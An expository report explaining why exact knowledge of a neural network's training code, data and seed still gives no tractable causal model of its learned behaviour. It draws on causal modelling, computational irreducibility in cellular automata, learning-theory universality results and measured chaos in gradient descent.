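# Why exact knowledge of training code gives no tractable causal model of learned behaviour

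## What the training code fixes and what a causal model must answer

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes in numbers representing a picture or a sentence, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and puts out numbers representing a label or the next word. The multipliers are adjustable and are called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. A separate program, the training code, sets the weights instead of a person choosing them by hand. It starts from random weights and adjusts them little by little using a body of examples. The finished network's abilities and errors result from this process.

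Training is unusually open to inspection. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that its ingredients are explicit and measurable, and they attribute the difficulty of understanding it to its complexity. A developer who keeps the code, data and settings has a full specification of the trained network before it exists. But without training again, the developer generally does not know how the network would have turned out had the training been different. The reason depends on exactly what training computes and what a causal model is for.

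### Training as one repeated step

Training needs a score. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on some examples; for a language model, it is high when the model gave little probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A training step computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. Write θ_t for all the weights after step t, B_t for the batch used at that step, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. The plainest version of the rule is then

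θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η · g(θ_{t−1}, B_t).

The batch changes from step to step, and many training programs also keep running averages of past gradients. Both are bookkeeping. If θ includes the step number and those averages along with the weights, a single map h does the work every time, and a run of T steps is

θ_T = h(h(… h(θ_0) …)), with h applied T times.

Together, these steps make up the training map, the function that takes initial weights, data, settings and seed to the trained network's weights, θ_T. A training run is one execution of this function with every input fixed. A function φ then measures the trained network's behaviour, so φ(θ_T) might be the loss on one test sentence or the share of medical questions answered correctly. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), a paper on predicting the effect of training data, sets up the problem in this way, as a learning algorithm followed by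 a measurement.

The program draws the initial weights at random and shuffles the examples, but a computer's random numbers normally come from a formula that starts at a chosen number, the seed. The same seed gives the same initial weights and the same order of examples, so fixing it makes the training map deterministic, except for tiny arithmetic differences that parallel processors can add.

Asking what would have happened without certain training examples is a question about one run if the seed is fixed, and about an average over seeds if it isn't. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of any prediction into two terms: the squared distance between the prediction and the average outcome, and the variance of outcomes around that average. If the seed varies, no method can remove the variance. Fixing the seed makes the variance zero and leaves only error that a better method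 could in principle eliminate. If removing some data lowers a network's average accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, but accuracy typically varies by a full point from seed to seed, one retraining with a new seed would give very little evidence about the data's effect.

Determinism of this kind does not guarantee predictability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes the two. An outcome is determined if earlier conditions and the laws fix it, and it is predictable for a particular person if that person can work it out in advance. Limited computing power or chaos can prevent prediction in a fully deterministic world, and parts of a world without determinism could still be highly predictable. The French mathematician Laplace imagined an intelligence that could calculate the future because it knew every force and position in nature. A developer has the exact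 laws and starting state of a training run, but lacks that intelligence's unlimited power to calculate and so may be unable to predict the result. Even before choosing a seed, however, a developer may know from past runs roughly what accuracy to expect.

### The code is already a causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value from its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill. Cut down to two variables, with the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the model reads

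Flame = Gas level
Meat cooked = Flame

where each scale runs from 0 to 3 and the gas level comes from outside the model. With the gas at 3, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done.

To intervene on a variable is to set it to a chosen value from outside while the other mechanisms keep working as before. The modeller deletes that variable's equation and writes the chosen value in its place. Setting Flame = 1 gives rare meat and leaves the gas at 3. Setting Meat cooked = 1, perhaps by swapping in a rare steak from the kitchen, does not change the flame. "Meat cooked = Flame" and "Flame = Meat cooked" are the same equation in ordinary algebra, but in a causal model the first means that changing the flame changes the meat, and the second means the reverse. *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (2021) gives a policy example, rent control, which replaces the equation for an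 apartment's rent with a fixed figure.

Setting a value also differs from observing it. A barometer falls before a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both, so pushing the needle down by hand brings no rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a barometer to show why a correlation is not enough to predict the effect of an intervention. A developer who compares existing networks could likewise mistake a correlation for an effect. If the networks trained on more program code are also larger, the code may have contributed nothing to their better reasoning.

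Training code fits the definition of a structural causal model. Its variables are the values of every weight at every training step. The update rule gives the equation for each variable, whose direct causes are the batch and the weights one step earlier. The initial weights, data, settings and seed come from outside the model. No variable depends on a later one, so the equations have exactly one solution, which running the code computes. Training a network with a billion weights for a hundred thousand steps gives a hundred trillion equations, and many of the variables have a very large number of direct causes.

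Researchers who simulate societies and epidemics already treat their programs this way. *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated epidemic on a square grid, where each cell is a person who is susceptible, infected or recovered. The paper gives one equation for each person at each time step and treats the random draws as external inputs. A lockdown is then an intervention that sets the transmission rate to zero for a period. The same construction applies to training, with weights in place of people and the learning rate in place of the transmission rate.

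One technical worry is that a program is a list of instructions, not a set of equations. Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, define intervention on a program directly as holding a variable at a chosen value and ignoring any later instruction that would overwrite it. They show that programs in general violate some logical rules that hold for structural equations. In their example, two neighbours, Bea and Cam, would each go to help a third unless they saw the other already on the way. If both look at the same moment, both go, but if one is already going, the other stays at home. So "both would help" is true, and "if Bea were going to help, Cam would too" is false. This happens because the model leaves out when Bea sets off, and Ibeling and Icard note that giving every variable a time index prevents it. Weights in training are already indexed by step,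 so holding a weight at zero for the whole run is a different intervention from setting it to zero once, at step 500. *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (2020) reports that, once the random bits are fixed, a suitably well-behaved class of programs is equivalent to structural causal models under any intervention. In training, the seed fixes those bits.

A causal model of the finished network is different from this model of training. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as three equations that lead from an input through two hidden layers to an output, and treats switching off a hidden unit as an intervention. The weights stay fixed, so the model can show what the network would do with that unit switched off, but not how training produced the unit.

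So the developer has an exact causal model of training, and the only possible dispute is whether anyone can use it.

### What would make a causal model tractable

Suppose a company trains a medical assistant on textbooks, journal articles and posts from a patients' forum, and an engineer asks whether its advice on drug doses would be better if the company had left out a tenth of the forum posts. The engineer can use the training code to find out, but this means removing those posts, repeating the whole training run and testing the new assistant. If the original run took two months, the new run will take two months as well.

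An engineer who deletes the posts from the training file and reruns the code with the old seed changes both the data and its order, because the shuffle will put the remaining examples into different batches. The result therefore mixes the two effects. Ilyas and Engstrom instead attach a multiplier to each training example. A multiplier of 1 keeps the example, and 0 removes its contribution to the gradient while leaving every batch otherwise unchanged.

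In the rest of this report, a causal model is tractable if it meets three conditions. It must predict the effects of interventions with less compute than retraining would take. Its predictions must be correct over a stated range of interventions. Its variables must be ones that a developer can set and measure.

The point of having a model is to save computation. Ilyas and Engstrom ask that a predictor be "fast to compute" as well as accurate, since finding the actual result generally means retraining. Any saving has to account for the computation used to build the model. A formula that took five hundred training runs to fit is worthwhile for someone with ten thousand questions, but not for someone with three.

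The range matters because a model can fit all the observed data and still fail when someone intervenes. Dyer and colleagues compared stand-ins for their epidemic simulator that need less compute. They found that stand-ins fitted only to runs without interventions could misjudge the effects of interventions and lead policymakers to worse policies. Stand-ins also fitted to simulated interventions closely matched the simulator on the interventions of interest. Dyer and colleagues choose that set of interventions in advance, and anyone who claims to predict training should do the same. A rule that holds for removing up to a tenth of the forum posts may not reliably predict the effect of removing all of them.

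The variables should be quantities that people want to know or can change. Policymakers want unemployment rates and case counts from a simulation, not the state of every simulated person. Similarly, a developer can change the share of forum posts in the training data, the learning rate or the length of training, and can measure accuracy on dosing questions. Hardly anyone needs to know how such a change would affect a single weight.

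None of this is impossible in principle. In linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data, Ilyas and Engstrom note that a closed-form expression gives the effect of reweighting the examples, with no training loop to repeat. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) treats training as a function from initial to final weights and solves it exactly for a bowl-shaped loss. The one-weight version takes a line. If the loss is ½Hθ², where H measures how steeply the bowl curves, the gradient is Hθ, each step multiplies the weight by (1 − ηH), and

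θ_T = (1 − ηH)^T · θ_0.

With ηH = 0.1, a hundred steps shrink the weight to about 0.00003 of its starting value. A calculator gives the effect of a different learning rate or a longer run in seconds. This training code has a tractable causal model, so repetition alone cannot be the obstacle. In a real network, the gradient depends on the weights in a far more complicated way, the multiplier changes at every step, and the product does not reduce to a formula like this one.

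### Three obstacles that can occur separately

Writers who say that training is "too complex" to predict may mean several things. Perhaps no method can reach the result with much less computation than the run itself. Training may also be sensitive, so that tiny differences grow into large ones. A third possible obstacle is the choice of variables, because the summary quantities people care about may not have definite effects. The distinctions matter because a remedy for one obstacle may do nothing for another.

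The amount of computation required can be an obstacle on its own. When engineers simulate heat spreading through an oddly shaped engine block, small errors fade, and the temperature at a given point is a good variable. The simulation may still take hours, and each new design needs another one until somebody finds a shortcut. Training could be like this. Neighbouring runs might stay close together and accuracy might respond steadily to the share of forum posts, but the developer would still have to do a training run to learn what the response is.

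A process can be very sensitive to its starting point even when its result is easy to compute. One example is to double a number between 0 and 1, drop the whole-number part, and repeat. After fifty rounds, the answer is the fractional part of 2^50 times the starting number, which a computer finds almost at once. But fifty doublings multiply any difference in the start by about a quadrillion, so a change in the fifteenth decimal place can move the answer anywhere between 0 and 1. A developer who knows the initial weights exactly can repeat a training run without this problem. But an intervention creates a difference between two runs, and an approximation that uses less compute adds small errors at every step. Both the difference and the errors can grow in the same way.

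The Alignment Forum post *but where do the variables of my causal model come from* uses a medical example to show why the choice of variables matters. Some studies find that raising cholesterol increases heart disease and others find the reverse. Total cholesterol combines LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. Let risk be LDL minus HDL, in made-up units. Raising the total by 10 raises the risk by 10 if the increase is all LDL and lowers it by 10 if it is all HDL. The question "what does raising cholesterol do?" therefore has no single answer, even though the arithmetic is simple and not sensitive to small changes. "Remove a tenth of the forum posts" may be ambiguous in the same way, since the posts removed could be careful reports from nurses or rumours. The philosopher James Woodward holds that different choices of variables can lead to different causal conclusions about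 the same system, and that some choices are better than others.

Full access to a system does not reveal which high-level variables describe it well. Jonas and Kording applied the standard analytical tools of neuroscience to a microprocessor in which they could observe everything, and the tools failed to recover meaningful high-level properties of the chip, as Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) recount in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. This failure reflects more on the tools than on the chip, because a processor does have good high-level variables, based on the registers and adders its engineers designed it around. Training code comes with no comparable plan of the network it will produce.

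## Whether the result can be computed without running the training

Engineers can find the effect of any intervention on training by retraining, without needing a theory, but testing combinations of interventions can take too many runs. Suppose the company with the medical assistant faces ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether to keep the forum posts and whether to use the higher learning rate. To learn the effect of each change separately, the engineers need one run with the usual settings and one for each change, or 11 in total. But two changes together may have an effect that neither has alone. Dropping the forum posts might do no harm if the journal articles stay, but a lot of harm if the articles are dropped too. Testing every pair of changes as well brings the total to 56 runs, and testing every combination takes 2^10, or 1,024. At two months each, 1,024 runs would take about 170 years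 one after another. Running them in parallel would take less time but the same amount of computation.

Random variation between seeds further increases the number of runs needed. Suppose a change affects accuracy by 0.3 points, as in the earlier example, and the standard deviation between seeds is one point. If the engineers average n runs with the change and n without it, the difference between the two averages has a typical error of √(2/n) points. Reducing this error to 0.1, a third of the effect, takes n = 200, so eleven settings take 2,200 runs. Designs that alter several choices in each run can require fewer runs, provided the effects roughly add up. Each run also produces a complete network, which the engineers can test on any number of behaviours.

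A method that gave the same answers with less computation would be very useful. The idea that some processes have no such shortcut comes from the study of much simpler machines.

### Rule 110 and computational irreducibility

A cellular automaton of the simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white, with a rule that gives every cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule picks black or white for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. With 1 for black and 0 for white, Rule 110 has this table:

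| Left, self, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next colour | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The lower line, read as a binary number, is 110. Start with a single black cell. Its neighbours are white, so it sits in the middle of 010 and stays black. The cell to its left sees 001 and turns black, and the cell to its right sees 100 and stays white. Repeating this gives

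```
000001
000011
000111
001101
011111
110001
```

and the pattern goes on growing to the left. Over longer runs, small structures travel across a regular background and collide in complicated ways.

In Rule 128, by contrast, a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black in the previous step. Every black block loses one cell at each end per step, so a block of w cells has w − 2t cells left after t steps. This formula gives the block's width after a thousand steps without running them, and nobody has a comparable formula for Rule 110.

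In papers from the mid-1980s, the physicist Stephen Wolfram named the property that Rule 110 seems to have, computational irreducibility, and he later discussed it at length in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). A process is computationally irreducible if its exact outcome cannot be found faster than by running it. In Wolfram's words, finding the outcome takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". He distinguishes this from chaos, where prediction fails because the starting conditions are not known exactly. Irreducibility would remain an obstacle even for someone with all the information, such as a developer who has the code, data and seed.

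The argument for it starts from universality. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110, given a suitable starting row, can carry out any computation that a computer can. It can therefore imitate any machine built to predict it. If such a machine always reached the answer first, Rule 110 could imitate it and finish sooner than itself, which is impossible. Wolfram concludes that nothing can systematically outrun a universal system. This is a good reason to doubt that a shortcut exists for all starting rows, but many particular rows may still have shortcuts. The argument also leaves out the extra steps that imitation takes. If Rule 110 needs ten steps to imitate one step of the predictor, a predictor that is only twice as fast as Rule 110 leads to no contradiction.

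Wolfram extends the claim well beyond the universal cases. The book's Principle of Computational Equivalence, which is a conjecture, implies that practically every process whose behaviour is not obviously simple is irreducible. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, was still asking for a proof of whether finding the nth cell in one column of a single automaton takes work that grows at least in proportion to n.

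### What irreducibility would rule out

A process may seem irreducible only because the program used to compute it is inefficient. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) illustrates this with the task of counting bacteria that divide once per generation and never die. One program adds a cell for every division, which takes 2^n − 1 additions for n generations. Another doubles the total each generation, which takes n doublings. A third computes 2^n by repeated squaring, in a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of n. For 32 generations, they need 4,294,967,295 additions, 32 doublings and five squarings respectively.

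Tabatabaei Ghomi asks what would be impossible if a process were irreducible, since Wolfram's definition leaves "steps of computation" vague. The reading closest to Wolfram's own work relies on the theorem that no single algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop (the halting problem). The theorem still allows a collection of algorithms, each correct for a large class of programs. Biologists and physicists don't need a single method that predicts everything.

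On another reading, a process is irreducible if no formula gives its result directly. This is too weak, because in the bacteria example the doubling program uses no such formula and is still faster than adding cells one by one. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye offered a stricter definition, which requires that no other procedure's running time grow more slowly with n, and that every alternative pass through approximations of the same intermediate states. However, a program whose running time grows more slowly is only guaranteed to be faster when n is large enough. In Tabatabaei Ghomi's example, the cell-by-cell program is faster than a wasteful version of the doubling program for up to about ten generations.

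Finally, one might call a process irreducible if predicting it is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method solves every case exactly in a reasonable time. Seating wedding guests so that friends share a table and enemies don't is NP-hard, yet people find acceptable seating plans. Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility rules out only predictions that cover all cases, extend over unlimited time, or have unlimited precision. No working science meets those standards, so a process that can't be predicted to them may still be predictable in the ordinary sense.

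### Predicting a blurred picture exactly

Experiments by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld support the claim about precision. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, they tried to find simplified versions of all 256 rules through a method they call coarse-graining. They grouped the cells into blocks of N, ran the automaton N steps at a time, and replaced each block with one new cell according to a fixed scheme. The scheme works if, from every starting row, running the original automaton and then simplifying gives exactly the same result as simplifying first and then running some other automaton on the new cells.

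Rule 146 produces patterns that look random at small scales. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced each block of three cells with a black cell if all three were black and a white cell otherwise. The simplified pattern follows Rule 128 exactly, so the subtraction formula predicts how the large black regions shrink.

They coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 they could not coarse-grain were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals, and they did not know whether more computing power would have changed that. The search grows quickly with block size. There are 65,534 ways to sort four-cell blocks into black and white, excluding the two that make every block the same colour, and more than four billion ways to sort five-cell blocks.

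The most striking success is also the least informative. Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained Rule 110, which is universal, to Rule 0, which turns every cell white after one step. They marked a block of five cells black if it was 01010 (with 0 for white and 1 for black) and white otherwise. Rule 110 can never produce 01010, so every block is white after the first step. To see why, note that Rule 110 produces a 0 only from 000, 100 or 111. If the first 0 of the pattern came from 000 or 100, the next triple begins with 00 and must be 001 to produce a 1. The triple after that begins with 01, which always produces a 1, but the pattern needs a 0 there. If the first 0 came from 111, the next three triples must be 110, 100 and 001. The last triple then begins with 01 and produces a 1 where the pattern needs its final 0.

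The coarse description is therefore always correct and takes no computation to run, but it tells us nothing useful. Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge this in their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, with the words "however trivial". The total of 240 includes cases like this, so it should not be taken as the number of rules with a useful simplification. Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for a better example and found one in a 14-colour automaton designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, which is universal, meaning it can imitate any computer. Its design leaves some entries in the rule table open. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these with a rule that leaves the cell unchanged, a four-colour version kept track of three kinds of lasting structure and ignored everything else, so it gave a modest amount of real information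 about the original automaton.

So a process can be irreducible in full detail and still have an exact description at a coarser level that takes little compute. For training, such a description is useful only if it includes what the developer cares about, such as the accuracy of the model's advice on drug doses. The work on automata does not guarantee that a description like this exists.

### A run of fixed length, and rare behaviour

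Two of Tabatabaei Ghomi's three conditions hardly apply to training. The developer chooses the number of steps, T, in advance, so the run always stops and the halting problem does not arise. Wolfram likewise connects undecidability with the final outcome of a process after perhaps infinitely many steps. Rates of growth matter little to a company with one run of a hundred thousand steps. A method that took a hundredth of the computation at that length would be very useful to the company, even if it were useless at every other length. The method would also only need to work for runs that resemble the company's own, rather than for all conceivable training runs.

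Researchers can already predict some results of training in advance, but how precisely depends on the result. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to smaller runs, in which the final loss falls as a power of computation, data or model size. These laws have held over many orders of magnitude, and they let researchers estimate the final loss of a large run before paying for it. The same paper reports much less success in predicting when a network will withstand inputs altered to mislead it, or which settings will train it well. The final loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions, so it can be predictable even when the individual predictions are not.

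Averaging doesn't help when the question is about one rare behaviour. Suppose the medical assistant recommends a dangerous dose in one answer out of 10,000. This changes its overall accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so a forecast of accuracy to within half a point can't show whether it happens. Ordinary measures of forecasting success can hide the problem. Tabatabaei Ghomi uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened, and runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for confident forecasts that are always wrong. If a dangerous habit appears in one training run out of a thousand, a forecaster who always calls it impossible gets an almost perfect score of 0.002 on average, despite missing the one run where the habit appears.

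Still, a behaviour can be rare without being finely balanced. Suppose a network chooses between two doses by scoring each and picking the higher. If the scores will be 2.00 and 1.97, a forecast must be accurate to about a hundredth to identify the winner. If they will be 2.00 and 0.50, a rough forecast is enough, however seldom patients ask that question. Asking about rare behaviour therefore pushes the developer towards needing more precise forecasts, which irreducibility could prevent, but how much more precise depends on the gap between the scores. No theorem about irreducibility establishes how wide these gaps are in a trained network.

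### Whether training is irreducible at all

Wolfram believes that machine learning depends on irreducible computation. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, he builds small stand-ins for neural networks out of cellular automata. In one, each cell follows either Rule 4 or Rule 146 at each step, and "training" means switching the rule at one random place and keeping the switch if the result gets no worse. The goal is a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps, and this simple process reaches it easily. Different random switches lead to different solutions, most of which look like complicated behaviour that happens to last 50 steps. A person can build a tidy solution with one well-placed use of Rule 146, but the random process usually doesn't find it.

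Wolfram infers from such examples that machine learning picks out ready-made pieces of irreducible computation that happen to do the job, and that there will be no general explanation of how a trained system works. He allows for what he calls pockets of computational reducibility, and gives the smooth loss curves seen during training as a likely example. He leaves open whether those pockets will include things that people care about.

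Wolfram's demonstrations show that a blind search can find solutions nobody can easily read. He expects the evolved patterns to be irreducible because of the Principle of Computational Equivalence, but he does not prove it. He extends the argument from a few hundred cells altered at random to billions of weights adjusted by gradients only by analogy. His claim is also mostly about the computation inside the finished system. A network could be hard to explain even if it were easy to predict how removing a tenth of its data would affect its accuracy.

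Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved a more definite result about stochastic gradient descent, the update rule described earlier, with one example per step. They showed that if any efficient algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size) can learn a kind of task from examples, then a neural network of manageable size trained this way can learn it about as well. Their proof builds a network whose initial weights contain a memory and computing parts, so that the training steps carry out the other algorithm. A method that quickly predicts the result of every training run therefore seems unlikely, because it would also predict the result of every efficient learning algorithm.

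The result depends on the batch size and the precision of the gradients. Abbe and Sandon also proved that it fails when each step averages over a very large batch and the gradients contain a little noise, because averaging obscures the individual examples that the imitation needs. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that imitation works if the batch size times the rounding error in the gradients is below 1/8. With 1,000 examples per batch, that requires gradients accurate to 13 binary digits. If the rounding is much coarser, training can do no more than methods that learn from averages alone. Abbe and colleagues note that real networks often train with only a few bits of precision.

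Ordinary networks also start from random weights, with no computer built into them. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022) proved in *On the non-universality of deep learning* that this makes a difference. For example, take a function that adds up a list of +1s and −1s and gives the remainder after division by 8. A standard, fully connected network with random initial weights cannot learn it efficiently from noisy examples, assuming that a certain problem in cryptography is as hard as cryptographers think. Because random weights favour neither sign of any input, a network that could learn this function could equally well learn every version of it in which the signs of some inputs are secretly flipped, and that would solve the cryptographic problem.

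Ordinary training is therefore not a universal computer in Abbe and Sandon's sense, and their theorem doesn't prove that it is irreducible. This doesn't mean that a shortcut exists, because a process that can't learn remainders may still be impossible to predict without running it.

*On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang, 2018) encodes the computation in the training data instead. It mainly studies a support vector machine, a model much simpler than a neural network that separates two classes with a flat boundary, and extends the result to neural networks with one hidden layer. A weight of +1 stands for true, −1 for false and 0 for a value not yet computed. A short series of chosen training examples makes the updates act as a logic gate, and a longer series makes them act as a whole circuit. Repeating the same series runs the circuit again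 on its own output. Predicting whether the first weight will ever become positive is then extremely hard in general, at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

These results describe the worst case. An adversary picks the examples and their order, and "ever" may mean an astronomical number of passes through the data. Real training data, such as medical textbooks, is not arranged to act as logic gates, and a company can find the result of its own T-step run by running it. The construction does show that the difficulty can lie entirely in the fine detail. Chatziafratis and colleagues point out that the support vector machine's weights settle close to a single best solution while the circuit runs. Standard methods find that solution directly, and with it the approximate final loss and weights, without following the training. The sign of the first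 weight is hard to predict because it depends on the small movements that remain.

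## How small differences between training runs grow

Repeating a training run with the same seed and the same arithmetic produces the same network, so to find the effect of a change, a developer has to compare two runs that differ. The difference between the resulting networks depends partly on what the developer changed and partly on whether training shrinks or enlarges small differences. Sensitive dependence, the defining feature of chaos, means that tiny differences in starting conditions grow into large differences in outcome.

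### The Lyapunov exponent and the prediction horizon

Suppose two runs start a small distance d_0 apart, and let d_t be the distance between them after t steps. In a chaotic process, the distance grows by roughly the same factor at each step for as long as it remains small:

d_t ≈ d_0 · e^(λt).

λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. A positive exponent means sensitive dependence, and a negative one means small differences shrink toward zero. The earlier rule, which doubles a number and drops the whole-number part, doubles any small difference each round, so its exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69.

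A forecast remains useful until its error exceeds some tolerance. Setting d_t equal to the tolerance and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

t = (1/λ) · ln(tolerance / initial error).

Under the doubling rule, an initial error of one millionth grows to one hundredth in about 13 rounds. Starting more precisely delays this only slightly, because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the precision. Each thousandfold reduction in the initial error adds only about ten rounds.

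In training, the "initial error" is the difference that an intervention makes or the error in an approximate training step.

### Gradient descent with one weight

Gradient descent can be chaotic even when there is only one weight to adjust. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, illustrate this with the loss

V(w) = w⁴/4 − w²/2.

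Its graph has two valleys, at w = −1 and w = 1, with a ridge between them at w = 0. The gradient is w³ − w, so one step with learning rate η is

w → w − η(w³ − w).

Each step multiplies a small difference between two runs by 1 + η − 3ηw², the derivative of the right-hand side. The Lyapunov exponent is the average, over the run, of the logarithm of this factor's absolute value.

At the bottom of either valley, the factor is 1 − 2η. If η is between 0 and 1, the factor lies between −1 and 1, so small differences shrink and the weight can settle at 1 or −1. With η = 0.1, the factor is 0.8 and the exponent is about −0.22.

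On the ridge, however, the factor is 1.1, so differences grow. If one run starts at 0.00000001 and another at −0.00000001, they move slowly away from the ridge in opposite directions, and after about 200 steps one is near 1 and the other near −1. A change of the same size at that point has no lasting effect. A run can therefore be very sensitive to small differences in its first steps without being chaotic in the long term.

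Once η passes 1, each step overshoots the bottom of the valley by more than the last, and the weight no longer settles there. As η rises further, the weight first alternates between two values, then cycles through four, and so on until its path becomes chaotic, with some ranges of η in which it becomes regular again. At η = 2 the step is

w → 3w − 2w³,

which happens to have an exact solution. Write w = √2 · sin θ and use the identity sin 3θ = 3 sin θ − 4 sin³ θ:

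3w − 2w³ = √2 · (3 sin θ − 4 sin³ θ) = √2 · sin 3θ.

Each step triples the angle, so

w_t = √2 · sin(3^t · θ_0).

Tripling the angle also triples any small difference between two angles, so the exponent is ln 3, or about 1.1. If two angles start 10⁻⁸ apart, the difference reaches order one after about 17 steps (ln(10⁸)/ln 3). Metagradients, the derivatives of a trained network's output with respect to a choice made before or during training, can grow in the same way.

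This process is very sensitive, but it is not computationally irreducible, because the formula is a shortcut. Suppose the starting angle is a whole number of hundred-millionths of a full turn. Complete turns do not change the sine, so a computer can work with remainders and use repeated squaring, as in the bacteria example. It then needs about 25 multiplications to find the exact angle after a million steps. The heat-flow simulation discussed earlier is the reverse case, so we cannot infer from training's sensitivity whether it has a shortcut.

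Some averages also remain predictable. The weight is above 1 when the angle is between 45 and 135 degrees, a quarter of the circle. For almost every starting point, repeated tripling spreads the angles evenly around the circle, so over a long run the weight is above 1 for about a quarter of the steps. Forecasting the weight at a given step from an approximate start, however, becomes impossible after a few dozen steps.

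### Exponents measured in a small network

Jiménez-González and colleagues then measured the exponent in a real network with one hidden layer and about 51,000 weights, which learned to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. To exclude randomness, they computed each gradient from all 60,000 training images (full-batch descent) and kept the learning rate constant. They chose 50 random sets of initial weights, made five copies of each, and shifted every weight in the copies by at most 10⁻⁸.

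At a learning rate of 10, the distance between a network and its copies grew exponentially for about 30 steps and then levelled off. The average exponent was about 0.68, so the distance nearly doubled at each step. By the horizon formula, a difference of 10⁻⁸ would reach 0.01 in about 20 steps. Jiménez-González and colleagues found no positive exponent at small learning rates. The shift to exponential growth came between rates of about 1 and 10.

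These rates are far higher than usual, but the networks still learned. They reached 90% accuracy on new images in the fewest steps at a rate of about 7.5, which is also where nearly every starting point began to show exponential growth. Training failed at a rate of 20. The same pattern appeared on two other tasks and in a small convolutional network, a type designed for images.

The bowl-shaped loss from the first section helps to explain why large learning rates matter. Its factor of 1 − ηH exceeds 1 in magnitude when the curvature H is greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate. In the double-well example, the curvature at the bottom of each valley is 2, so the limit is η = 1. In the MNIST network, the largest curvature settled close to 2/η at learning rates of 7.5 and 10.

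In a follow-up by the same group, *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) tested whether one number per step is enough to detect the chaos. For each step, they listed the squared distances between the network at that step and the network at every other step of the run, then compressed the list into a single number. Measuring the distance between runs with this number alone gave a similar exponent and showed chaos beginning at similar learning rates.

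Across starting points, the time when the exponential separation ended had a correlation of 0.69 with the time when the accuracies of two nearly identical networks stopped rising and falling together. At learning rates below about 7.5, 26 runs from almost the same start ended with similar values of the summary number, but at higher rates the values varied widely.

This method is useful for studying a finished run, but it doesn't remove the need to train the model, because calculating the number for any one step requires the weights from all the other steps.

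### The effect of changing one weight

Those experiments used unusual learning rates, so they don't show whether ordinary training is sensitive too. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Butterfly Effect* with a conventional learning rate. In most of their experiments, they trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, for about 25,000 steps to sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes.

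In one experiment, researchers trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, and added a small perturbation to the copy's weights. They then trained both to the end with the same batches, the same random distortions of the images, and deterministic arithmetic. Without the perturbation, the two networks ended up identical, so any difference at the end was due to the perturbation. Earlier experiments had given the copies different batches after the split, so their results reflected both the sensitivity of training and a continuing supply of new differences.

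Their main measure is the loss barrier, the largest rise in loss along the straight line between two trained networks' weights. To find it, they mixed the networks' weights in varying proportions, measured the loss of each mixture, and subtracted the average of the two networks' own losses, weighted in the same proportions. In the double-well example, the line from −1 to 1 crosses the ridge, which gives a barrier of 1/4. Two networks in the same bowl-shaped valley have no barrier between them.

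Changing a single weight at the start of training, by less than the rounding differences that hardware normally introduces, was enough to produce a barrier. But when Kwok and colleagues applied the same small perturbations 0.5% of the way through training, after about 125 steps, the barriers were much lower. Halfway through, only a perturbation about a tenth the size of the initial weights left any barrier. The double well behaves similarly at a small learning rate, where a nudge matters on the ridge but not after the weight has gone down one side.

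Two networks can behave identically and still have a barrier between them, because the units in a hidden layer can swap places, along with their weights, without changing the output. Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered the units of one network to match the other as closely as they could, but the barriers did not fall. A better matching method might still lower them. The networks' internal responses to the same images also differed, which suggests that training had produced different functions, although average accuracy stayed at about 89%.

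Training was less sensitive to perturbations when the network had fewer, wider layers or when the learning rate rose more slowly at the start. Combining these changes reduced the barriers further but did not eliminate them for perturbations made at the very beginning.

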